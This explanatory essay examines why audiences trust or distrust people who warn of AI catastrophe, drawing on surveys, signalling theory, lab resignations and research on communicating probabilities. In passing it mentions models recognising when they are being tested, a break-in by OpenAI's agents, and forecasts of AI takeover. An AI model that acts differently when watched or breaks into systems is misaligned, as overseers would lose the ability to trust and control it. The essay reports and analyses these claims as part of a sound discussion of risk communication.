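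Many people who warn of catastrophe also think it probably won't happen. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of 1,580 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more.

Several forecasters have made predictions that 2027 will test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194* (2026), expects critics to announce that the worriers are "discredited" if the year passes quietly. He thinks the worriers should then lose some credibility, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Donald Trump roughly a 29% chance when others gave him 1%. Someone who had considered Silver and the others equally likely to be right would have lowered their confidence in Silver from 50% to 42% after a Clinton victory.

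That seems about right for some of the warnings and too lenient for others. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris wrote in November 2026 that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives normally within a year. Someone who thought his figure and a critic's 1% equally likely to be right should, after a quiet year, lower their belief in his figure from 50% to 45%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If he meant 10%, spread evenly, the risk is about 1% a year, and one quiet year is almost no evidence against his estimate.

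Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027. Suppose "likely" means 60% and their critic says 10%. If it doesn't happen, a reader who began with 50% belief in their forecast should lower that to about 31%. They would have failed to predict when the technology would arrive, but nobody would have learned whether it would have been dangerous. Several years without incident *after* it arrived would be much better evidence against the people who fear it. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), likewise warns readers to check which event a forecast refers to. He reports that Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, which is a claim about harm as well as speed.

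## Why audiences trust or distrust the person who warns

People judge the forecaster herself as well as her record, because even a good record of predicting AI's abilities does not settle whether AI is dangerous. They ask whether she knows her subject, whether she means what she says, and what she stands to gain.

### Competence, honesty and concern

A driver whose mechanic says the brakes are about to fail has to decide whether the mechanic understands brakes, whether he is saying what he believes, and whether he cares about the driver's safety or only about selling brake pads. The answers can differ, since a skilled mechanic may invent faults and an honest one who likes his customers may be bad at finding them.

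People lose a reputation for competence by making visible mistakes or speaking confidently about matters outside their field. They lose a reputation for honesty by hiding a conflict of interest or saying one thing in public and another in private. An audience stops believing a warner's concern is sincere when she seems to benefit from their fear. Better data can restore confidence in her competence, but it helps much less if people suspect her of lying, because they will suspect the data too.

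*No harm in being self-corrective* describes experiments in which people rated researchers' expertise separately from their benevolence and integrity. Researchers who presented their findings as definite seemed less trustworthy and less credible than those in a neutral comparison group. Researchers who called their findings preliminary were rated no lower than the comparison group. A forecaster who claims certainty to sound competent may therefore have the opposite effect.

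People also look for signs that a scientist has nothing to hide. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 telephone survey of 1,253 Americans in which 68% said that openness about data and methods matters when they decide whether to believe a finding. The figure was 63% for disclosure of who paid for the work and 55% for publication in a peer-reviewed journal. An employee whose warning is based on what she saw inside a company usually can't publish the data, so her audience has to rely more on her character.

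### How Americans rate AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The study, which the journal PNAS Nexus published, used the Annenberg Public Policy Center's national surveys. About 1,500 to 1,700 adults took part in each round. They rated each field on 13 items covering credibility, prudence, bias, self-correction and benefit. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher scores are more favourable:

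| | AI (2025) | Science in general (2025) | Climate science (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans rated AI scientists nearly as competent as scientists in general (0.26 points lower) but considerably less trustworthy (0.59 points lower).

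Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating mainly to a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences, the item with the lowest score. But when they compared AI with science in general, the gaps in trustworthiness, shared values and personal benefit were at least as large as the gap in unintended consequences. In the comparison with climate science, unintended consequences showed the largest gap, at 0.66.

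People who give AI scientists a low score for unintended consequences may still believe a warning, because someone who expects AI research to go wrong already agrees with part of it. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. The Annenberg items cover AI scientists as a group, including both a researcher who builds a system and a colleague who resigns over it, so the scores don't show which of them the public trusts more.

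The ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although many more people had started using AI. They depended little on politics. Liberals rated AI science 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with gaps of 0.85 for science in general and 1.32 for climate science in 2023. At least until early 2025, people who warned about AI therefore had an advantage that climate scientists lack, because few listeners had taken a side based on their party.

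### When the messenger makes little difference

If people distrust AI scientists, the same message might work better from someone else. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested a similar idea with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Participants read a text from either a scientist or a journalist, saying that AI would either help or harm the environment. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

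| Message | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a journalist gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a message mattered a great deal and the messenger hardly at all. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured, which was how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With so many comparisons, this result could easily be chance. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Hafner and colleagues on how households choose their heating, which varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was. Again, only the framing of the message had much effect.

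These experiments cast some doubt on the idea that a warning needs a famous or much-loved messenger, but they leave out the hardest case, in which two experts disagree in public and the listener has to choose between them. The journalist in the AI experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on scientific authority, and neither messenger had anything to sell. Participants also read only one short text, which nobody contradicted. The messengers' motives are likely to matter more when experts disagree.

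### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative. A driver believes a passenger who shouts that a lorry is coming, because both of them want to survive. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such statements can convey less as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

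A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because someone who did not believe the claim would have good reason to avoid the act. A fishmonger who says his oysters are fresh is engaging in cheap talk. If he eats one from the same tray, he gives his customers a better reason to believe him, because he probably wouldn't eat it if he thought the oysters were off.

How much better can be worked out from two probabilities: how likely the act is if the claim is true, and how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose a company would warn about its product with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not, perhaps because warnings attract attention. Its warning then doubles the odds that the danger is real (0.8/0.4). Suppose also that an insider who can see whether the danger is real would give up a fortune with probability 0.05 if it were and 0.005 if it were not. Her sacrifice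 multiplies the odds by ten. For a listener who starts with a 10% belief in the danger, or odds of 1 to 9, the results are:

| What the listener observes | Odds multiplied by | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| The company warns | 2 | 18% |
| The company stays silent | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| The insider makes the sacrifice | 10 | 53% |
| The insider does not | 0.95 | 9.6% |

Few people give up a fortune even when they are sure of a danger, so listeners can learn almost nothing about whether an insider believes the danger is real from the fact that she stays in her job.

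A sacrifice is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to make it when the danger is real. Even a large sacrifice may not meet this condition, because someone who enjoys dramatic gestures might make it either way. The number of insiders also matters. If a company has 1,000 employees who decide independently, and each has a 0.5% chance of resigning in protest when there is no danger and a 5% chance when there is, about five will resign in the first case and about 50 in the second. At least one resignation is practically certain in both cases, so a newspaper reader who learns that somebody has resigned learns almost nothing about the danger unless she also knows how many stayed.

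### Are extinction warnings advertising?

In the example, the company's warning is weak evidence because the company might have given it anyway. Many critics think the same is true of the AI industry's warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies worth a trillion dollars have to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. A customer may infer that such a technology can also handle routine office work. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product, and he does not accuse the warners of lying.

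Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* observes that describing AI as dangerous supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which is useful when those companies are raising money from investors. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, doubts that people in the industry are the most trustworthy sources on where AI is heading.

The usual reply to the claim that these warnings are marketing is that they would be terrible marketing. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, points out that politicians responded to the warnings of September 2026 by calling for hearings and pauses, just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.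 The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same legislation. Axios had earlier found several chief executives privately worried about a movement to ban AI, and it cites a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively.

Anthropic's share sale in November complicates the reply. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the offering valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion, ten weeks after the warnings that were expected to frighten investors away. But nobody knows what the company would have been worth without them. The warnings may have lowered its value by making investors fear regulation, or raised it by convincing them that the technology was powerful.

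Both sides tend to treat the audience as one group. The same sentence about extinction could attract an investor, put off a parent and alarm a senator. It could also help a company raise money one year and weaken its legal position the next.

The marketing theory also explains some warnings much better than others. Prospect notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger in his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and he had no AI product to sell. The theory fits best when the warning comes from a chief executive, particularly one who is about to ask investors for money, and poorly when an employee says something embarrassing about the company. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote publicly that the company did not yet have a plan to solve that problem for superintelligence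 and was not clearly on track to find one. His post, quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, seems unlikely to help Anthropic sell its products.

People who warn from outside the companies may also have interests. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It also reports that the next wave of such funding depends on the AI companies' share sales. According to Big Technology, whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers.

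If someone stands to gain from a warning, that is a reason to give their word less weight, but it does not show that the warning is false. A locksmith who warns of burglaries profits from the warning, but a householder can check it against the burglary figures. No such figures exist for human extinction, so someone who discounts an interested party's warning about it is left roughly where they started and should not conclude that they are safe.

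### What Hinton and Coxon gave up

Two resignations have done more than most to persuade people that warnings about AI are sincere. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could, as Prospect quotes him, "talk about the dangers of AI". He was 75, had worked there for about ten years and was near the end of a long and successful career, so giving up his senior job was probably a modest financial sacrifice.

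Hinton's departure from Google removed a reason to doubt his warnings, regardless of how much he gave up by leaving. While he worked there, a listener might have wondered whether he was promoting the company's products or holding back criticism of them. Leaving removed much of that doubt. He was also questioning the value of his own life's work, which few scientists do lightly.

Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes him as a 27-year-old, Cambridge-trained mathematician who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Announcing his resignation on 8 September 2026, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million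 people saw his posts.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees had to stay for six months before they could keep any of their shares. If he had waited another two months, he could have taken his first shares and then published the same posts. Mills contrasts him with researchers who left other companies after years of work, presumably with their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar signal when he refused to sign OpenAI's promise of silence, because he stood to lose his shares.

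But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him whether this damaged his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from his answer. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and said he would donate them if he thought it would change anything. People ridiculed him online, and within days he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

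How the shares reflect on Coxon's sincerity depends on whether warnings work as marketing for AI companies. He stood to profit if they do, but if they reduce the companies' value, keeping his shares meant that speaking out lost him money. Either way, his remark made him look less principled, and an audience that judges honesty and concern by a person's behaviour will notice that more than whether he stood to gain or lose money.

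His later promise is also a weaker signal than his resignation, because he can delay or withdraw a promised donation but can't get the Anthropic shares back by changing his mind. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, makes this point about Clark's revocable pledge to give away 80% of his equity. The pledge may well be sincere, and it is evidence of generosity, but it isn't evidence that Clark fears AI, because a founder who thought AI was perfectly safe could make the same pledge.

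### Why a sincere warning can be wrong

A sacrifice is mainly evidence that someone believes what she says. Suppose a listener is 50% sure that a researcher believes her own warning, and that believers resign in protest ten times as often as non-believers. If she resigns, he should become 91% sure that she believes it. How much this should raise his estimate of the danger depends on how accurate such beliefs are. If 60% of researchers in her position would believe in the danger when it was real, and 40% would when it was not, then even certainty about her sincerity multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5 (0.6/0.4). That would raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 14%.

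The much larger jump to 53% in the earlier example assumed an insider who could see whether the danger was real, such as an engineer who had found a crack in a pressure vessel. No researcher has seen a superintelligent AI, so Coxon's position is closer to the second example.

People have made great sacrifices for false beliefs. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops unharvested because they expected Christ to return on 22 October. This gave their neighbours excellent evidence that the Millerites were sincere, but very little evidence that they were right about the date.

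Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems, because their judgments are not fully independent. Hubinger and another Anthropic employee publicly supported Coxon, but people at one company read the same internal results and talk to each other. Anthropic also presents itself as the safety-minded company, so people who were already worried about AI are more likely to apply there.

### Expertise in AI and expertise in extinction

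Prospect objects that reporters rarely asked how Coxon and Hubinger had arrived at their claims, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains that the news treats people from the industry as experts to be held in awe and labels their critics "sceptics". She thinks society needs many kinds of expertise to deal with AI companies.

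The objection is stronger against some of Coxon's claims than others. He is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, because he worked with them and Hubinger confirmed it. He is also a good witness to his claim, made to Mills, that models often recognise when someone is testing them, since he saw this every day. His accusation that neither company was acting responsibly is harder to assess. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do.

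Whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on how capable AI becomes, which researchers at the leading companies are well placed to judge. It also depends on whether such a system would turn against people, whether it could obtain or make weapons, and whether governments would notice in time. A pretraining researcher has no special training in biology, military security or politics. Even within computer science, someone who builds AI may not have studied its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, measured how familiar each of them was with safety research.

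Nobody is an expert on human extinction by AI, so the objection that someone who warns of it lacks expertise applies equally to a chief executive who says that AI is safe and to a linguist who calls the danger a fantasy. The lack of experts is a reason to consult more people and treat any estimate as uncertain, but not to conclude that the risk is zero.

Big Technology goes further, calling the risk "completely unquantifiable" and saying that a figure such as 10% only makes guesswork look like mathematics. The complaint about false precision is fair. But the newsletter also says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely, and anyone deciding how seriously to take them is already making a rough estimate. Stating that estimate as a number at least lets other people see it and argue with it.

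### What conduct does to credibility

When AI companies warn of catastrophe, people look at the companies' behaviour for signs that they believe the warning. Patients may do the same with a doctor who tells them smoking kills but smokes himself. The doctor can be right, but if his patients had no other evidence about tobacco, his habit would reasonably make them less worried.

Anthropic gave audiences a specific commitment to judge it by. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing when it had no significant lead over its competitors. It argued that pausing would not make the world safer if less careful companies carried on.

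The argument is coherent, because if Anthropic paused for a year and a reckless competitor took its place, the danger might be greater than before. Coxon, who is hardly sympathetic to Anthropic, said his former colleagues understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. But a company that cared only about profit would give the same explanation, since it is the best one available.

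Suppose a sincere company would have a 50% chance of dropping the pledge and an insincere one an 80% chance. Someone who was 50% sure that Anthropic was sincere should lower that to about 38% after it drops the pledge. This is a real loss of trust, but it is far from proof that the company never meant its warnings.

The change does more damage to the company's promises. A pledge to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition, which was not a surprise in 2026, was making it more expensive. Outsiders now have reason to expect that it will revise other voluntary commitments if they become costly enough. In its defence, Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is more honest than keeping a promise on paper while planning to break it. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that researchers lost no trust by admitting that their findings were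 tentative, but they were correcting claims, and people who have relied on a promise may be less forgiving when someone takes it back.

Companies can rebuild some credibility by doing things that cost them money. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies called for stricter rules and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of some models. A pause costs more than a speech, so it deserves more weight. But companies may have other motives for pausing, such as avoiding lawsuits or, as Coxon alleged at Stanford, keeping worried employees from leaving. A company that stayed paused while its competitors caught up would give much stronger evidence that it believed its own warnings, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation.

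## How to state a risk so that it is understood and believed

People can trust a source completely and still misunderstand a risk it describes. In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the warning, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

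Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. This worried him more than the State Department's mistake, because they had all worked on the same sentence and thought they agreed about it. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and he began to wonder whether the members had also disagreed about the first twenty-eight without realizing it.

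### Words and numbers

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied a few phrases to odds:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% |

Sherman Kent and a colleague first drew up a table matching eleven phrases to numerical odds, but analysts' evidence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions. Kent also wanted to keep the word "possible" for events nobody could put odds on, and never to modify it. Some colleagues pinned the table to their walls and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets", but admitted they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however hard the writer works at it.

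According to a note with the table, analysts who wrote that Fidel Castro was "unlikely" to shoot down an American spy plane meant there was about a one in four chance that he would. "Unlikely" sounds reassuring, even though a one in four chance of disaster is an enormous risk.

Other organisations later adopted their own tables, which don't match. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It means 66% to 90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% to NATO.

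The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as the IPCC intends. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the numbers people attached to the terms varied widely, overlapped, and were sometimes in the wrong order. Showing people the conversion table helped only slightly.

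People's interpretations also drifted towards the middle, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10%. If a forecaster uses it for a 3% risk and a reader takes it to mean 15%, the reader thinks the risk is five times as high as the forecaster does. The same drift makes readers too relaxed about a 95% risk. A forecaster can't correct for this by choosing a stronger word, because she doesn't know how each reader will interpret it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another who takes it to mean at least 75%.

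*Verbal probabilities* notes that people interpret words such as "unlikely" partly by how bad the outcome would be, so the same word may suggest one number for a minor infection and a different one for death. Many organisations still prefer words, the paper explains, because they worry that a number looks more exact than the evidence allows. But a forecaster can avoid false precision by giving a range, such as "between 5% and 20%", which also shows the reader how imprecise the estimate is.

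Forecasters should put the number in the same sentence as the word, not in a table at the back. Readers then know what the forecaster thinks, although people may still disagree about whether the number is large. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%. That is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die. Kent's table has no phrase for 15%, which falls in the gap between "almost certainly not" and "probably not".

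### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Higher scores mean more trust:

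| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly change trust in the number or in the writers. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. When the researchers repeated the test using only the unemployment figure, the caveat again lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

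The third group's caution is reasonable, because "somewhat higher or lower" could mean a few thousand people or half a million. These readers learned that the figure could be wrong, but not by how much. A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found the same pattern and advises against replacing a known range with a general remark about uncertainty.

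A range is only useful if readers can tell whether it is wide. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide, and both groups thought the figure was about equally uncertain. A forecaster who gives a range of 1% to 20% should therefore say that it is very wide, and perhaps explain that someone who believed the risk was 20% would act quite differently from someone who believed it was 1%.

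These experiments concerned facts about the present, such as how many people were out of work. People expect the future to be uncertain, so they might react differently to a forecast, although in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment a stated probability made people more willing to follow advice. The evidence shows that giving an honest range reduces trust in a source little, if at all, at least on ordinary subjects, but it doesn't show that a number will make people believe a warning.

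### Whether anyone should give a probability of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They accept that people can sensibly put probabilities on unique events, but argue that nobody has a good way to estimate this one.

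A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, as a car insurer does, or by calculating it from a theory they both accept. Scientists do some of each for asteroids. They estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use physics to work out roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither similar past cases nor such a theory. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine.

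Counting the people AI has killed so far would not help estimate the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal expects such a count to give a very low probability, but only for today's technology, which is not what most people who fear extinction worry about.

That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that lasted months, in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another:

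| | Lower quarter of answers below | Middle answer | Upper quarter of answers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found mostly speculation that anybody might offer.

A good track record can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that an examiner would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones,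 about 100,000 would be enough, because luck would affect both scores in nearly the same way. But nobody could answer 100,000 questions with any care, so the conclusion still holds.

They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some forecasting sites use a scoring rule that gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean towards the top of her range. This last point is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% equally plausible should act as though the chance were about 5%. She would be exaggerating only if she said 10%.

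Their political argument doesn't depend on this arithmetic. When a government restricts what people may do, it owes them a reason they could accept, and "an expert feels the risk is 10%" isn't one. The argument is aimed particularly at rules against publishing powerful AI models for anyone to use, which would burden some companies and researchers much more than others.

### What happens when nobody gives a number

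Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for such events are useful and can inform policy. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has a professional interest in the answer. The best argument for her view, which also counters Big Technology's complaint about false precision, is that advice given without a number still depends on an estimate, but readers can't see it.

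Suppose a safety rule would cost £1 billion and reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at £1,000 billion. By the formula for the action threshold, the rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above

1/(0.1 × 1,000) = 1%

An adviser who says the rule isn't worth the money implies that the chance is below 1%, even if she has never thought of a figure. The AI experts' middle answer of 3% would justify the rule and the superforecasters' 0.38% would not, so their disagreement affects the decision. If the rule cost only £10 million, the threshold would be 0.01%, and both middle answers would justify it.

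An adviser could also reject the rule for Narayanan and Kapoor's political reason, without estimating anything. But people who are afraid of AI can similarly complain that a government permitting a dangerous technology exposes them to a risk they haven't accepted, and that it owes them a reason too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to prove their case first. That principle is reasonable in most of life, although Marshall's managers relied on much the same one before the Challenger launch.

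Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable, which seems a fair question.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain how they reached a figure and what evidence they used, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They do not ask forecasters to stop publishing. They also want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates, which requires knowing the range.

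### What to report with the number

A forecaster can meet both sides' concerns by giving a range and explaining what it is based on, how much experts disagree, and what would change her estimate.

The range should come with an explanation of what it measures. In the 2022 tournament, half of the AI experts gave answers between 0.25% and 12%, and a quarter gave answers above 12%. This range shows how much the experts disagreed, and is not a margin of error like the one in an opinion poll. A single average hides that disagreement. When researchers surveyed AI specialists in 2023, the median answer to one question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could accurately report either number, but the two would leave readers with quite different impressions.

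Stating the basis of a risk estimate means saying whether the figure comes from past cases, a model or judgement. Estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly always come from judgement, and a reader who knows this can give them less weight than an equal estimate of asteroid risk.

The wording of the question also matters. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities of extinction, because it treats them as oracles and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. In the summer of 2024, they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

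The question was about researchers' greatest worry, so it would be wrong to quote the result as proof that they dismiss the danger. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about false information, which is already spreading. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about aligning and controlling AI separately, and those made up another 4%. The survey is good evidence that extinction was not the first concern of most AI researchers in 2024.

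The detail forecasters most often omit is what evidence would change their minds. Readers can't check a prediction about 2100 for decades. But if a forecaster says now that she would halve her estimate after a particular result, readers can find out within a year or two whether the result occurred and, if it did, whether she lowered her estimate as promised.

### Tests of messages about AI

A clear statement of a risk may still leave people unmoved. Several groups have tested which messages about AI persuade people, and most of these groups want the public to be more worried.

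*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The study came from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and two other organisations. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last with most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

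This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the weakest one persuades nobody or is only slightly less persuasive than the others. People also reported what would move them, but nobody checked whether they then signed anything. With three messages on each theme, one bad message can lower the average, as one about AI as a therapist did for mental health. In separate focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs seldom connected that concern with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

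Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction fared poorly because people are reluctant to think about death, have a weak grasp of exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare it with. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. They recommend that campaigners begin with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win general safety rules. Whether campaigners can honestly lead with jobs when their real fear is extinction is a separate question about what forecasters owe their audience.

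A warning about existential risk was much more persuasive at Harvard in March 2026, with a very different audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

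The rise in the median from 50% to 70% sounds like a larger change than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of the "40–60%" range and the next one up. A median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle move. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

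About 180 people came, all of whom had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book with that title. Their starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median answer of AI researchers in 2023, although people at Harvard were also told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Estimates shifted most among people who knew little about the subject, with nine of fifteen raising theirs and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The survey measured belief straight after the talk, so nobody knows what these people thought a month later. It also had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker.

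The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four short texts. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and one was a dramatic scenario of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance.

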